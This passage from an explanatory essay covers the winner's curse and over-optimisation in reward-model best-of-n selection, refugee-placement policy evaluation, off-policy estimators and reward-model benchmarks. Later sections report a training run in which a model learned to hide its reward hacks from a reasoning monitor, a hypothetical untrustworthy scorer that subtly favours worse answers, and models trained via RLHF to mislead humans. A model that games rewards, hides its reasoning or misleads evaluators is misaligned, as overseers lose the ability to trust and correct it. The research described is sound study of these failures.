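Soft selection also helped Khattar and colleagues' robot, but less reliably. The best setting raised safe completion from 47.8% to 52.2% with the over-responsive arm, and from 48.7% to 53.0% with an under-responsive arm. With random errors, safe completion rose only from 44.5% to 45.8%. The experimenters tried four settings for each error and measured them on the same 60 tasks, so the best results are probably partly due to luck. With 600 runs per setting, the best of four equally good settings would look up to about 2 percentage points better than it is.

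### Selection on the calibration data

HedgeTune is exposed to the same risk, because it picks the $n$ that looks best on a finite sample of true scores. The estimated true reward at that $n$ will therefore tend to be too high. Scoring new answers with the true judge would give an unbiased estimate.

The resulting selection loss is often small because the candidates are points on one smooth curve. In the invented example, any $n$ from 10 to 25 gives an average true reward of at least 6.2, compared with 6.4 at the peak.

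A more serious difficulty is that ordinary answers contain little information about the top of the ranking. To estimate $f(n)$ from $M$ randomly drawn answers, HedgeTune has to give the highest-ranked ones most of the weight. The estimate is then about as precise as an unweighted average of

$$M\,\frac{2n-1}{n^2}$$

answers. A sample of 1,000 is worth about 120 answers when $n = 16$ and only 20 when $n = 100$. *Revisiting the (Sub)Optimality of Best-of-N for Inference-Time Alignment* (2026) makes a related point about reward models, which may be accurate on a policy's typical outputs but not on the ones that best-of-n selects.

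Calibration may also fail to carry over to new tasks. Khattar and colleagues tested this with a different method, from *Temper and Tilt Lead to SLOP* (2026), which uses a small set of true scores to weight each part of the proxy. For each of the two arm errors, they fitted the weights for safety and progress on three tasks and tested them on the other 57. With the over-responsive arm, safe completion rose only from 52.3% to 53.9%. With the under-responsive arm, it fell from 54.2% to 48.8%, and safety violations rose from 3.2% to 5.1% of runs. The fitting used 90 decisions with 75 scored movements each, but all from the same three tasks. Selection was also sharper in the test than in the fitting, which may explain part of the failure.

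Results looked much better in one group of tasks, where safe completion rose from 68% to 86% under the over-responsive arm. Khattar and colleagues say they chose their example groups after seeing the results, so the average over all 57 tasks is a better guide.

Yano and colleagues' method doesn't need true scores. As answers to a question arrive, it fits two overlapping bell curves to the proxy scores and assumes that the higher one represents right answers. After at least 32 draws, it stops if the lower curve is wider and the number of draws has passed the estimated $n^*$. With the reward model that had the most trouble, this improved accuracy on the affected problems and saved many draws. Where more draws kept helping, it didn't improve accuracy. Because the method uses no true scores, it can't over-fit them, but it relies on right answers scoring higher on average, which it can't verify.

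### Is it really a winner's curse?

A winner's curse can arise even when the scorer is deterministic. Chance still determines which answers the policy produces, and therefore which of the reward model's errors can affect the selection. Chance in training also helps determine what those errors are, as Coste and colleagues' results with ensembles suggested. In the original example of the curse, an oil company's estimate of a tract's value is likewise fixed once its experts have written it down.

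The main objection is that the winner's curse is an overestimate, whereas the hacking threshold is the point after which true value falls, and either can occur without the other. Among equally good options, the winner's score is too high but its true value never falls. Subtracting 100 from every proxy score in the invented example would make the winner's score far too low, but the same answers would win and their average true reward would still fall after 16 draws.

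"Winner's curse" is a reasonable name for the tendency to pick overrated answers, but "over-optimisation" better describes the fall in true reward. "Winner's curse" can also suggest the wrong remedy, because scoring the chosen answer again with a fixed reward model gives the same score.

The scorer's errors are not like luck at all if they are deliberate. Suppose developers can check answers only with a weak judge, and they use a more capable but untrustworthy model as the scorer. That model could follow the judge's ratings closely and still favour the worse of two answers whenever the judge rates them almost equally.

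Suppose the weak judge's rating and the true quality are independent standard normal variables, and the scorer ranks answers by 0.9 times the rating minus 0.1 times the quality. With 100 answers, the winner has an average rating of 2.49 and an average true quality of −0.28. If the scorer ranked by the rating alone, these averages would be 2.51 and zero. The developers would hardly notice the difference in rating. In tests on mathematics problems, the share of correct solutions similarly fell considerably before the weak judge's ratings dropped.

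## Refugee placement: when splitting the data does not remove the optimism

In the experiments with reward models, researchers could score the winner again with a better judge. A resettlement agency that wants to place refugees where they will find work cannot do this, because it knows whether each past refugee found work in the town where the agency sent them, but not whether they would have found work in any other town.

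In 2018 Kirk Bansak and colleagues proposed filling this gap with a model trained on past arrivals to predict each refugee's chance of employment in each location. They then used a program to choose the placements that maximised total predicted employment within each location's capacity. To estimate the benefit, the team compared the predicted employment rate under the new placements with the actual rate under the old ones.

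The same predictions were therefore used to choose the placements and to evaluate them. *Winner's Curse Drives False Promises in Data-Driven Decisions*, by Hamsa Bastani, Osbert Bastani and Bryce McLaughlin, calls this *model-based evaluation* and argues that it can be badly optimistic even when the evaluation uses a second model trained on separate data.

### Errors that survive a split

A policy $\pi$ here gives a person with characteristics $x$ the treatment $t$ with probability $\pi(t\mid x)$. The treatment might be a town, a drug or a discount. Let $Q(x,t)$ be the true average outcome, $\hat Q(x,t)$ the evaluating model's prediction, and $R = \hat Q - Q$ the model's error. Model-based evaluation averages $\hat Q$ over the treatments that the policy chooses, so its bias is

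$$\text{bias} = \mathbb{E}_x\Big[\sum_t \pi(t\mid x)\,R(x,t)\Big].$$

This is the optimism gap again. It depends only on errors for the treatments the policy chooses, whereas ordinary accuracy checks average errors over the treatments people received in the past.

To see what splitting the data does, divide the error into two parts, $R = B + \varepsilon$. Here $B$ is the average error over all training sets of the same size, and $\varepsilon$ is the noise in one particular training set. If the same data produce both the policy and the evaluation, $\varepsilon$ causes the ordinary optimizer's curse. If the evaluating model comes from separate data, its noise is independent of the policy and averages zero over the policy's choices. The expected bias is then

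$$\mathbb{E}\Big[\sum_t \pi(t\mid x)\,B(x,t)\Big].$$

Splitting the data doesn't change $B$. If the two models are of the same kind, they tend to have the same $B$, so a policy that follows the first model's highest predictions will favour treatments that the second model also overestimates. If they are of different kinds, the remaining bias could go in either direction.

### An accurate model that picks the worst dose

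Suppose the treatment is a dose $t$ between 0 and 1. The outcome rises in a straight line from 0 at $t=0$ to a maximum of 1 at $t_0 = 0.9$, then falls in a straight line to 0 at $t=1$. There is no noise, and the analyst has unlimited data from doses spread evenly at random. The analyst fits a line $\beta t$ by least squares, which gives

$$\beta = \frac{\mathbb{E}[t f(t)]}{\mathbb{E}[t^2]} = \frac{1+t_0}{2} = 0.95 ,$$

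where $f(t)$ is the true outcome. The line keeps rising, so the analyst chooses $t=1$ and predicts an outcome of 0.95. The actual outcome is 0. A random dose would have given 0.5 on average, so the analyst promises an improvement of 0.45 and causes a loss of 0.5.

The mean squared error of the line is $(1-\beta^2)/3$, or about 0.03. The outcome's variance is only 0.083, so the line leaves 39% of it unexplained. But moving the peak to $t_0 = 0.99$ reduces the unexplained share to 4%, and the line then predicts 0.995 for a dose whose outcome is still 0.

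A second analyst with separate data would fit the same line and confirm the prediction. With the peak at 0.9, doses above 0.99 have an average outcome of only 0.05 in the separate data, but the analyst would miss this by fitting another line instead of looking at outcomes near the chosen dose.

### Regularisation alone

No straight line can fit that curve, but a more flexible model could. Analysts have to *regularise* flexible models, which means pulling their estimates towards simpler ones so that they don't follow the noise. Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin show that regularisation can cause optimism even when the model family contains the truth.

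In their example, refugees go to location A ($t=0$) or location B ($t=1$), and nearly all go to B. Each refugee has one characteristic $x$, drawn from a standard normal distribution. If we set the example's scale to 1, the outcome is $x$ plus noise in both locations, so placement makes no difference. The analyst fits

$$\hat y = \beta_1 t + \beta_2 x + \beta_3 t x$$

by *ridge regression*, which minimises the mean squared error plus a penalty $\lambda$ times the sum of the squared coefficients. The true coefficients are 0, 1 and 0. For refugees in B, however, $tx$ equals $x$, so their data show only that $\beta_2+\beta_3$ is 1. The squares add up to 1 if $x$ gets the whole effect but only to one half if the two terms share it equally, so ridge regression tends to split it equally.

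The model is then right about B but predicts only $x/2$ in A. For a refugee with $x=-1$ it predicts −1 in B and −0.5 in A, so the policy sends this refugee to A. Refugees with a positive $x$ go to B. The predicted average outcome is

$$\mathbb{E}[x\,;\,x\ge 0] + \tfrac12\,\mathbb{E}[x\,;\,x<0] = \frac{1}{2\sqrt{2\pi}} \approx 0.20 ,$$

while the true average is zero under any policy. A second model trained on new refugees would split the effect in the same way and report the same gain.

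The equal split is a limiting case. If 1% of refugees go to A and $\lambda = 0.01$, the coefficients in a large sample are about 0.67 and 0.33, and the false gain is 0.13. Regularisation adds only about 0.001 to the mean squared error of predictions for past placements, where the noise has a variance of 1, so the increase would be hard to detect by checking accuracy.

A fresh sample of the same size would repeat this error, so it is not ordinary sampling noise. It is not fully systematic either, because analysts weaken the penalty as they get more data, and the error would eventually disappear if the share of refugees in location A stayed fixed. It persists in the paper's theorem because that share shrinks as the sample grows.

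### A simulation in which placement can't help

The three researchers then built an artificial version of the American refugee problem, with 43 locations and refugees whose characteristics matched published proportions. A refugee's chance of employment was the average of a personal score and a location score. Suppose two refugees have scores of 0.8 and 0.2, and two towns have scores of 0.5 and 0.1 and room for one refugee each. The expected number employed is $\tfrac12(0.8+0.2) + \tfrac12(0.5+0.1) = 0.8$ whichever refugee goes to which town. As long as every location is full, no placement policy can beat random placement.

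They trained models on 33,000 simulated refugees and optimised the placement of 1,000 new ones, repeating the evaluation 250 times. The 2018 method, which fits boosted decision trees separately for each location, produced apparent employment gains of around 60%. Bansak's team and another group have estimated gains of 22% to 75% for real refugees. Penalised logistic regression and random forests gave smaller false gains than the boosted trees, but larger ones in other versions of the simulation. All three kinds of model were well calibrated, meaning that their predicted chances of employment roughly matched actual employment rates.

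The other group had checked its estimates by retraining the model on bootstrap resamples of the training data. When the three researchers tried this check, the bias was at least as large as before for logistic regression, smaller but still large for boosted trees, and mostly gone for the forests.

Bootstrap resamples reuse the original refugees, so they share some of the original noise. The simulation shows that the published method can estimate a large gain where none exists. It didn't include an evaluating model trained on entirely separate refugees, so the evidence that a full split can fail comes from the two constructed examples. The researchers point out that the simulation also doesn't show that real placement policies are ineffective.

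### Fifty-three papers out of 55

To find out how common model-based evaluation is, the researchers searched the 2015 to 2024 issues of *Management Science*, the journal that published Smith and Winkler's original paper. The search returned 875 papers. A language model narrowed these to 111, which the researchers checked by hand. They found 55 papers that estimated a model from data, used it to optimise a decision and reported the benefit. Of these, 53 used model-based evaluation.

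Thirty-five of the 53 papers evaluated the policy with the same model that had produced it. Only four used held-out data to train a separate evaluating model, and all 53 used the same kind of model to produce the policy and to evaluate it. Twenty-five papers gave the most common defence, that the model predicted accurately, and 19 relied on the stability of the results. Nine reported confidence intervals, but none of the intervals accounted for the optimisation.

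These numbers show how many papers are exposed to the bias. They don't show how much any paper overstated its gain.

### Counting only the placements that happened

*Inverse probability weighting* avoids predictions altogether. Suppose the agency used to place refugees at random with known probabilities. By luck, some of them went to the location that the new policy would have chosen. The method uses only these refugees and gives more weight to those whose placement was less likely:

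$$\hat V_{\text{IPW}} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N \mathbf 1\{A_i = g_i\}\,\frac{Y_i}{p_i} .$$

Here $A_i$ is the location where refugee $i$ went, $g_i$ is the location the new policy assigns, and $Y_i$ is 1 if the refugee found work and 0 otherwise. The number $p_i$ is the probability that the old procedure would have sent this refugee to $g_i$.

For example, suppose the agency sent 10% of 1,000 refugees to A and 90% to B, and the new policy would send 500 to each. About 50 of the 500 chosen for A actually went there, and each counts ten times. About 450 of the 500 chosen for B went there, and each counts 1.11 times. If 20 of the 50 and 135 of the 450 found work, the estimated employment rate is $(20\times 10 + 135/0.9)/1000$, or 35%.

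The estimate is unbiased because a refugee who matches with probability $p_i$ and is then weighted by $1/p_i$ counts once on average. It uses no model of employment, so errors in such a model cannot inflate it. However, the analyst must choose the policy without using the test refugees' outcomes, and the old procedure must have had some chance of sending each refugee to the location the policy chooses.

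The drawback is high variance. With 43 locations of equal size, only about 23 of 1,000 refugees would match. An employment rate of 34% measured on 23 people has a standard error of about 10 percentage points, so even a rise to 47% would be hard to distinguish from chance.

The *doubly robust* form uses a model to reduce this variance. It starts from the model's prediction for every refugee, then corrects the average using the errors on refugees who match:

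$$\hat V_{\text{DR}} = \frac1N\sum_{i=1}^N\left[\hat Q(x_i,g_i) + \mathbf 1\{A_i=g_i\}\,\frac{Y_i-\hat Q(x_i,g_i)}{p_i}\right].$$

In the ridge example, refugees with a negative $x$ who actually went to A did worse there than the model predicted. Weighting their errors correctly cancels the false gain on average. If the analyst knows the assignment probabilities and trained the model on separate data, the estimate is unbiased however bad the model is. If the analyst must estimate the probabilities, the estimate is still right in large samples as long as either the probabilities or the outcome model is correct, which is why it is called doubly robust.

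A good model helps because the variance depends on its errors. When the only randomness is in the old placements, the variance is

$$\frac{1}{N^2}\sum_{i=1}^N \frac{1-p_i}{p_i}\,\big(Y_i(g_i)-\hat Q(x_i,g_i)\big)^2 ,$$

where $Y_i(g_i)$ is the outcome that refugee $i$ would have in location $g_i$. Each squared error is multiplied by 9 if the old procedure used that location 10% of the time, and by 99 if it used it 1% of the time.

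Bastani, Bastani and McLaughlin consider "medium data" the most dangerous because it has enough cases to train a model that looks accurate and stable, but too few for a weighted estimate to contradict it.

### The reply from the refugee-matching researchers

The three researchers sent their criticism to Bansak's team before publishing it. Bansak, Paulson and colleagues (2026), in *Robustness of Refugee-Matching Gains to Off-Policy Evaluation Choices*, responded with weighted estimates from real American data. They had good reason to treat the past placements as nearly random, because the agency had placed refugees without regard to their expected employment. One set of analyses reused the exact models and placements from 2018. The other used newer models and the agency's placements from 2016. The main estimates of the gain in employment, in percentage points with 95% confidence intervals,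 were:

| | 2018 models and placements | Newer models |
|---|---|---|
| Model-based | 13.2 | 8.4 |
| Inverse probability weighting | 14.2 (−0.4 to 28.8) | 4.3 (−7.0 to 15.7) |
| Doubly robust | 9.6 (−4.5 to 23.6) | 8.5 (0.0 to 17.0) |
| Doubly robust, observed match rates | 10.8 (1.1 to 20.6) | 8.6 (2.4 to 14.8) |

The actual employment rates were 33.7% and 34.2%. The last row replaces the historical probabilities with the share of refugees chosen for each location who actually went there, which makes the estimate less variable.

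Bansak and colleagues ran ten analyses. In some they estimated the placement probabilities from refugees' characteristics, merged the smallest locations, or placed refugees one at a time as they arrived. The ordinary doubly robust gain ranged from 7.1 to 19.7 points and was higher than the model-based gain in seven of the ten analyses. They conclude that the original estimates show no evidence of a winner's curse.

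This is fairly good evidence that better placement would have raised employment, since all ten intervals lie above zero with observed match rates. The evidence about the size of the gain is much weaker. For the original placements, the ordinary doubly robust interval runs from a loss of 4.5 points to a gain of 23.6, so the model-based figure of 13.2 could be nearly 18 points too high or 10 points too low. The ten analyses also reuse two overlapping groups of refugees, so their agreement is less reassuring than agreement among ten separate studies would be. The paper's statement that the original results "were not driven by winner's curse bias" is plausible, but these intervals do not establish it.

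Bansak and colleagues suggest that their models avoided optimism because regularisation made them understate the differences between locations. The newer models are also Bayesian, so if the prior is reasonable, their predictions should be right on average even after selection, like the shrunk scores discussed earlier.

But flattening the predictions can also create false gains, as in the ridge example. Suppose two locations are identical except that one is much larger. The larger location's model correctly predicts a 60% chance of work for one refugee and 20% for another. The smaller location's model has too little data to tell them apart and predicts 40% for both. If each location has one place, the program sends the first refugee to the larger location and the second to the smaller one. It predicts 1.0 jobs, but the true expectation is 0.8 under either placement, so the apparent gain of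 25% is entirely false.

Regularisation can therefore make the estimate too high or too low, depending on what it pulls the predictions towards. The 2018 method is open to this error because it fitted each location separately. For the newer models, Bansak and colleagues combined the small locations in one model, which should reduce the risk because data from one small location can inform predictions for another.

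A randomised trial can measure the benefit without predicting how refugees would have fared elsewhere. According to Stanford University, Switzerland has been testing GeoMatch, the team's placement tool, in a large trial since 2020. Stanford HAI, the university's institute for human-centred AI, says that about half of the asylum seekers in the pilot receive a recommendation meant to improve their chance of employment after three years. Placement officers decide whether to follow it, so comparing the two halves measures the effect of giving officers recommendations, which may be smaller than the effect of following them.

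### Choosing a policy that the data can check

An organisation that can't run a trial may still be able to choose a policy that it can evaluate with its existing data. Bastani and colleagues proposed a method for this in October 2025, called *inference-aware policy optimisation*. For each policy they consider the expected improvement over past practice and the expected *z-score*, which is the improvement divided by the standard error of its weighted estimate. They then calculate the set of policies for which no alternative raises one of these numbers without lowering the other.

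When the choice is between one treatment and none, they start from each person's past probability of treatment and shift it in proportion to

$$\frac{\tau_n}{\eta_n}$$

until it reaches 0 or 1. Here $\tau_n$ is the estimated effect of treatment on person $n$, and $\eta_n$ is the variance of that person's weighted estimate. People with a clear benefit move quickly to certain treatment. People whose outcomes vary widely stay close to their past probability, where they add little noise to the comparison.

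Suppose a trial gave each of 200 people a 50% chance of treatment, and treatment raises everyone's average outcome from −0.1 to 0.1. The outcome has a standard deviation of 0.5 for half of them and 2 for the rest. Treating everyone would improve on the trial's average by 0.1, but the expected z-score is 0.97, below the roughly 1.96 needed for a significant result. The policy with the highest expected z-score, 2.06, treats all of the first group but only 53% of the second. It improves the average by only 0.053, but the chance of a significant result rises from about 16% to 54%.

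Bastani and colleagues tested the method on a trial of 22 text-message reminders for flu vaccination. They trained models on about 475,000 patients and evaluated policies on another 203,000. The model predicted that sending each patient the message with the highest predicted effect would increase vaccinations by 20%. Inverse probability weighting estimated the increase at 3.5%, which wasn't statistically significant. Only about 9,000 of the test patients had received the message this policy would have chosen for them.

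A policy from their method had about the same estimated increase of 3.5%, and this one was significant at the 95% level. A more cautious policy achieved half the increase but was significant at the 99% level. The model still greatly overestimated the gains from these policies. The method makes a real gain easier to confirm, but the size of the gain still has to be estimated from the test data.

They also simulated refugee placement with 9,455 test refugees. When location made no difference, none of the method's policies showed a significant gain, although the model predicted large ones. When location mattered slightly, the policy with the highest predicted employment did not show a significant gain, while some of the method's policies had similar gains that were significant at the 99% level.

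In the vaccination test, Bastani and colleagues seem to have picked the two policies they highlight after seeing how the candidates did on the test patients, which would bring back a small winner's curse. For practical use, they recommend choosing one policy before the evaluation, and they give a rule for choosing it based on the improvement and z-score the organisation wants.

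## What held-out data can show about an optimised policy

A resettlement agency can't see how a refugee would have fared in another town, but the developer of a language model can have the optimised policy answer new prompts at any time. The hard part is scoring the answers. Developers use at least four procedures that they might call held-out validation, and these can lead to opposite conclusions about the same policy.

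### Four checks

Suppose a reward model's score for an answer $y$ is

$$r(y) = v(y) + b(y) + e(y) ,$$

where $v$ is the true value. The shared error $b$ is what reward models trained in the same way on the same judges' choices get wrong on average. The individual error $e$ comes from the particular comparisons and random starting values behind this one model. The errors of the refugee-placement models split in the same way, and separate data removed only the individual part.

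- *Held-out pairs*: The developer keeps some comparisons out of the reward model's training and counts how often the reward model agrees with the judges about them. The answers usually come from the starting policy or from other existing models.
- *New prompts*: The optimised policy answers prompts that it didn't see in training, and the same reward model scores the answers.
- *A separate reward model*: Another reward model scores the optimised policy's answers.
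- *Fresh judgement*: People evaluate the optimised policy's answers, or a test with a definite result does, such as an answer key.

| Check | What it estimates | Errors it shares with the training signal |
|---|---|---|
| Held-out pairs | agreement with the judges on ordinary answers | the judges' biases |
| New prompts | average of $v+b+e$ for the optimised policy | all of them |
| A separate reward model | average of $v+b$, if its individual errors are unrelated to the first model's | $b$ |
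| Fresh judgement | average of $v$, plus the new judges' own errors | any bias the new judges have in common with the old ones |

Held-out pairs may also contain hardly any answers of the kind that the optimised policy gives, and the last column doesn't capture this weakness.

### Accuracy on ordinary pairs

In the invented best-of-n example, the scorer ranked answers correctly, except that the 1% it ranked highest were the worst. It picks the better answer in 97% of random pairs with different true rewards, because few pairs include an answer from that 1%. Yet the answer it scores highest out of 100 has an average true reward of 3.56, slightly worse than a random answer. A second scorer, which always recognises the best 9% of answers but ranks the others at random, is right on only 64% of pairs, but the answer it scores highest out of 100 has an average true reward of 8.0.

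Accuracy on pairs therefore needn't predict how good the optimised policy will be. Kim, Kang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation Through the Lens of Reward Overoptimization*, measured how well it does so for 14 openly available reward models. They used mathematics problems because an answer key shows which answers are right. For each of 500 problems, a policy gave 1,024 answers, and each reward model picked its favourite from samples of increasing size. The researchers fitted Gao and colleagues' best-of-n curve to the true results, giving $f(x)$, and to the reward model's own scores, giving $g(x)$, where $x$ is the square root of the KL divergence. Their "degree of overoptimisation" is

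$$\gamma = \frac{\int_0^k |f(x)-g(x)|\,dx}{\int_0^k f(x)\,dx} ,$$

where $k$ is the largest distance tested. For example, if $f(x) = x - 0.2x^2$ and $g(x) = x - 0.1x^2$, the area between the curves is 24% of the area under the true one, so $\gamma$ is 0.24. Despite its name, $\gamma$ measures a gap between scores and true results, which can be large even if the true results never decline.

Measuring $\gamma$ for one reward model takes more than 500,000 answers, so Kim and colleagues looked for a cheap test that would predict it. They tried 16 designs, all of which ask whether a reward model scores correct solutions above wrong ones. The table shows how much of the variation in $\gamma$ five of them explained ($r^2$), for policies based on Mistral and Llama models:

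| Correct solutions | Wrong solutions | $r^2$, Mistral | $r^2$, Llama |
|---|---|---|---|
| one, written by a person | one, from GPT-4 before preference training | 0.03 | 0.01 |
| one, rewritten by GPT-4o | one, from GPT-4 before preference training | 0.18 | 0.12 |
| one, rewritten by GPT-4o | one, from a randomly chosen model | 0.82 | 0.60 |
| three restyled versions of a GPT-4o answer | three restyled versions of a GPT-4o answer | 0.41 | 0.32 |
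| three, from randomly chosen models | three, from randomly chosen models | 0.89 | 0.71 |

The mathematics section of RewardBench, a widely used benchmark, uses the design in the top row, which predicted almost nothing. The solutions written by people averaged 219 tokens, compared with 407 for the machine-written ones. A reward model could therefore do well on such pairs by preferring short answers. Tests worked much better when the right and wrong solutions looked alike and came from many different models.

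The good designs probably look somewhat better than they are. Kim and colleagues built the tests from the same 500 problems on which they measured $\gamma$, and choosing the best of 16 designs is itself subject to the winner's curse. One design that predicted $\gamma$ with an $r^2$ near 0.9 explained only 74% of the variation in the results of PPO, a standard reinforcement learning algorithm, while another explained 83%. Kim and colleagues see this as an instance of Goodhart's law. With only 14 reward models, however, an $r^2$ of 0.83 has a 95% confidence interval from roughly 0.54 to 0.94. Both designs used the same reward models, so the comparison is more precise than that interval suggests, but a difference of 0.09 could still easily be chance.

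They then tested their design on programming and safety, with nine reward models and best-of-16 sampling. In programming, it predicted the results better than RewardBench and RM-Bench, the benchmark that uses restyled answers. In safety, RM-Bench scores were negatively correlated with the results. The new design had a rank correlation above 0.6, but with nine models a correlation must reach about 0.7 to be significant at the 5% level.

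*Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) also found accuracy to be a weak guide. Accuracy had a weak positive correlation with policy performance, and reward models with similar accuracy could lead to quite different policies. The paper's slides recommend using a fixed budget for more answers per prompt instead of more prompts. This fits Kim and colleagues' results, since more answers to the same prompt give a reward model more chances to make a serious mistake.

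*Personalized RewardBench* (2026) tests whether reward models can follow an individual's preferences. Its ranking of reward models had a correlation of 0.26 with their ranking in best-of-n and 0.37 with that in PPO. Two comparison benchmarks had correlations between 0.03 and 0.14. A ranking of just six models can produce all these values. With six models, chance alone gives a correlation of at least 0.37 about a quarter of the time, so the results don't clearly show that any of these benchmarks predicts how reward models rank in best-of-n or PPO.

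A good benchmark can still correlate weakly with policy performance. In *RewardBench 2* (2025), low-scoring reward models led to worse policies under PPO, but all those scoring from 49.8 to 68.5 led to similarly good ones. Perhaps the policies weren't optimised enough to expose the differences between those reward models. More worryingly, when the reward model and the policy were built on different language models, even the top-scoring reward models often failed to improve the policy. A benchmark that tests only the reward model can't detect this mismatch.

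Checking a reward model's reasons may predict the quality of the trained policy better than checking only its choices. *R-Align* (2026) studies generative reward models, which write an explanation before giving a verdict. Verdict accuracy only weakly predicted policy performance. A score that also took the explanations into account had a correlation of 0.947 with policy performance on one benchmark, HelpSteer3. A reward model that picks the right answer because it is longer counts as accurate but will reward padding later, and its explanation may reveal this.

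The direct way to test a reward model is to train a policy on it and evaluate the policy. Frick, Li and colleagues (2025) call this the gold standard in *How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF*, but say it is too expensive to do routinely, so they too built cheaper tests to predict the result.

### The same reward model on new prompts

A policy can overfit its training prompts, for instance by memorising answers that happened to score well. Scoring its answers to new prompts reveals this, much as a held-out set reveals that a regression model has fitted noise. But these new scores can't reveal a mistake in the reward model that applies to every prompt.

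*Real-Time Aligned Reward Model beyond Semantics* (2026) describes a reward model that inadvertently learned to give high scores to answers containing apologies. Suppose an apology adds 1 point to an answer's score, and optimisation raises the share of answers with one from 5% to 90%. The average score then rises by 0.85 on the training prompts and by about the same amount on new ones. The developer would conclude that the improvement generalises, which is true of the score but not necessarily of the answers' quality.

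The paper looks for signs of over-optimisation in the policy's internal activations, which differed markedly between eight over-optimised answers and eight normal ones. The proposed method uses these activations to update the reward model as the policy changes. However, someone must first recognise over-optimised answers by other means to find out which activations are a warning sign.

### A separate reward model

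A developer can check an optimised policy by training two reward models on separate halves of the preference data, optimising the policy against only one, and scoring it with both. Lambert describes a 2022 experiment of this kind by Bai and colleagues. The policy's scores from the two models rose together at first. After about 150,000 training samples, further gains on the model used for training no longer carried over to the other.

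This check can reveal the individual error $e$, but both halves of the data come from the same judges, so both models learn the judges' biases. In the earlier Gaussian example, where truth and error have equal variances, the best of 100 answers scores 3.55 but has a true value of 1.77. If the second model's errors have a correlation of 0.5 with the first model's, it gives the same answer an average score of 2.66. The developer therefore sees a gap of 0.89 between the two scores, half the real gap between score and true value. In general, the visible share of the gap is 1 minus the correlation.

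*Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, measures overoptimisation as the gap between the optimised reward model's score and a held-out reference model's score. It illustrates this with Gao and colleagues' experiment, where the reference model is the gold reward, so its scores are correct by definition. If the reference is instead an ordinary second reward model, the gap will usually understate overoptimisation when the two models tend to make the same mistakes.

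Average scores from two reward models aren't directly comparable. The training formula depends only on the difference between two answers' rewards, so adding a constant to the scores of all answers to a prompt doesn't change the fit. These offsets don't affect which answer to a prompt scores higher, but they can create or hide a gap between the two models' averages. The developer can remove them by subtracting from each score the same model's average score for the starting policy's answers to that prompt. The two models' scores may also differ in spread, which needs a separate adjustment.

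A good second model can give results close to those from an answer key. Kim and colleagues used both an answer key and a strong reward model as judges. For the Mistral policy, the best of the 16 test designs had an $r^2$ of 0.94 when the answer key defined the true results and 0.88 when the strong reward model did. The worst had 0.03 and 0.02. But they chose this reward model because it had picked the most correct answers in best-of-64, which they could know only from the answer key.

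### Ensembles and the errors they share

Instead of keeping the other reward models for checking, a developer can combine several into an ensemble and optimise against that. If $m$ reward models have errors with variance $\sigma^2$, and any two errors have correlation $\rho$, the average of their scores has an error variance of

$$\sigma^2\left(\rho + \frac{1-\rho}{m}\right).$$

Adding reward models reduces only the second term. If their errors have a correlation of 0.5, five models are equivalent to 1.7 independent ones, and no number of models is equivalent to more than two. In the Gaussian example, the best of 100 answers has a true value of 1.77 with one reward model and 2.29 with five independent ones. With a correlation of 0.5, the true value is 1.98 with five models and at most 2.05 with any number.

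Penalising disagreement between the models, as Coste and colleagues did, doesn't remove this limit. The expected sample variance of the models' scores, with $m-1$ in the denominator, is $\sigma^2(1-\rho)$, which reflects only the errors that the models don't share.

Their ensembles worked well, but a gold model provided both the labels and the true reward, so the labels had no bias for the ensemble to learn. With human preferences, the error shared by the ensemble's members is probably larger and the benefit of ensembling smaller.

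*Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking* (2026) reviews this evidence along with a 2023 study by Eisenstein and colleagues. Ensembles often reduce overoptimisation, especially if their members differ before they are trained on the preference data, for example because they start from different language models. But Eisenstein and colleagues found that ensembles do not remove errors that their members share. Models with related training data, architectures and preference labels can have the same weaknesses, which optimisation can exploit.

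The correlation between pairs of models may not show how serious this is. According to *Evaluator Ensembles Under Reward Hacking*, concurrent work by Chen shows that pairwise correlations don't determine how often all the models fail together. Suppose three judges each misjudge 10% of answers, and any two both misjudge 1%, as they would if their mistakes were independent. The share that all three misjudge could still be anywhere from 0 to 1%, compared with 0.1% under full independence. A random sample of a few hundred answers would hardly distinguish these cases, but a policy that searches for answers all three judges overrate would perform very differently in each.

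### A penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, which gives developers something else to monitor. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run at Google in which a penalty for *reward hacks* accidentally applied to this written reasoning. A reward hack is a solution that earns a reward without doing the task as intended.

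Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), gives figures from a small training run that was not part of any production model. During training, hacking-related terms in the reasoning became 61% less frequent, but features of the solutions that are associated with hacking became 26% more frequent. The share of hacks that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%.

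If those features track the number of hacks, then for every 100 hacks at the start, 11 of them silent, there were 126 at the end, 46 of them silent. Silent hacks therefore became about four times as common. Hacks that the model did mention fell by only about 10%, from 89 to 80, while the terminology fell by 61%. The model may have come to describe them more briefly or in milder words.

The four checks also apply to the penalty, although it was not a reward model trained on preferences. The equivalent of testing on held-out pairs is testing how well a reader of the reasoning can spot hacks in the starting model's work. The reader would have done well, because the starting model mentioned 89% of its hacks. By the end of training, the same reader could have spotted at most 64%. Applying the same penalty to new prompts would have been misleading, because the model would have incurred it less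 often and so appeared to improve.

A separate reward model would have helped only if it scored the solutions. One that relied on the reasoning would have failed in the same way, even if another company had trained it on entirely different data. Independent training data matters less here than independent evidence for the score.

Whether fresh judgement would have detected the hacking also depends on what was examined. People reading the reasoning would have been reassured, and an automatic test that the hack could pass would not have detected it. Inspecting the finished solutions would have revealed the hacking, and Google's analysis detected it in much this way, by counting suspicious features in the solutions.

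In a comparable run where the penalty was no longer based on the reasoning, the model mentioned hacking at about the same rate throughout training. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the fall in open discussion. It doesn't establish that the penalty also caused the 26% rise, since models can learn to take more shortcuts in ordinary training.

### When people are misled too

When no answer key exists, evaluators often rely on human judgement as a last resort. Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024), in *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, tested how far that judgement can be trusted after a policy has been optimised. They distinguish the training reward, the judgement of a person with limited time, and actual correctness. Because the reward approximates the person's judgement, a policy that exploits the reward may also learn to exploit the person.

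They used two tasks where they could check correctness independently. In one, a model with 7 billion parameters read a passage of about 5,000 tokens, chose between two answers to a question and argued for its choice. In the other, a model of the same size wrote a program. The researchers trained the question-answering model against two reward models, one specific to the task and one based on votes from Chatbot Arena. The programming model received its reward when its program passed the two simplest tests for a problem. This imitated how people in a pilot study had checked programs.

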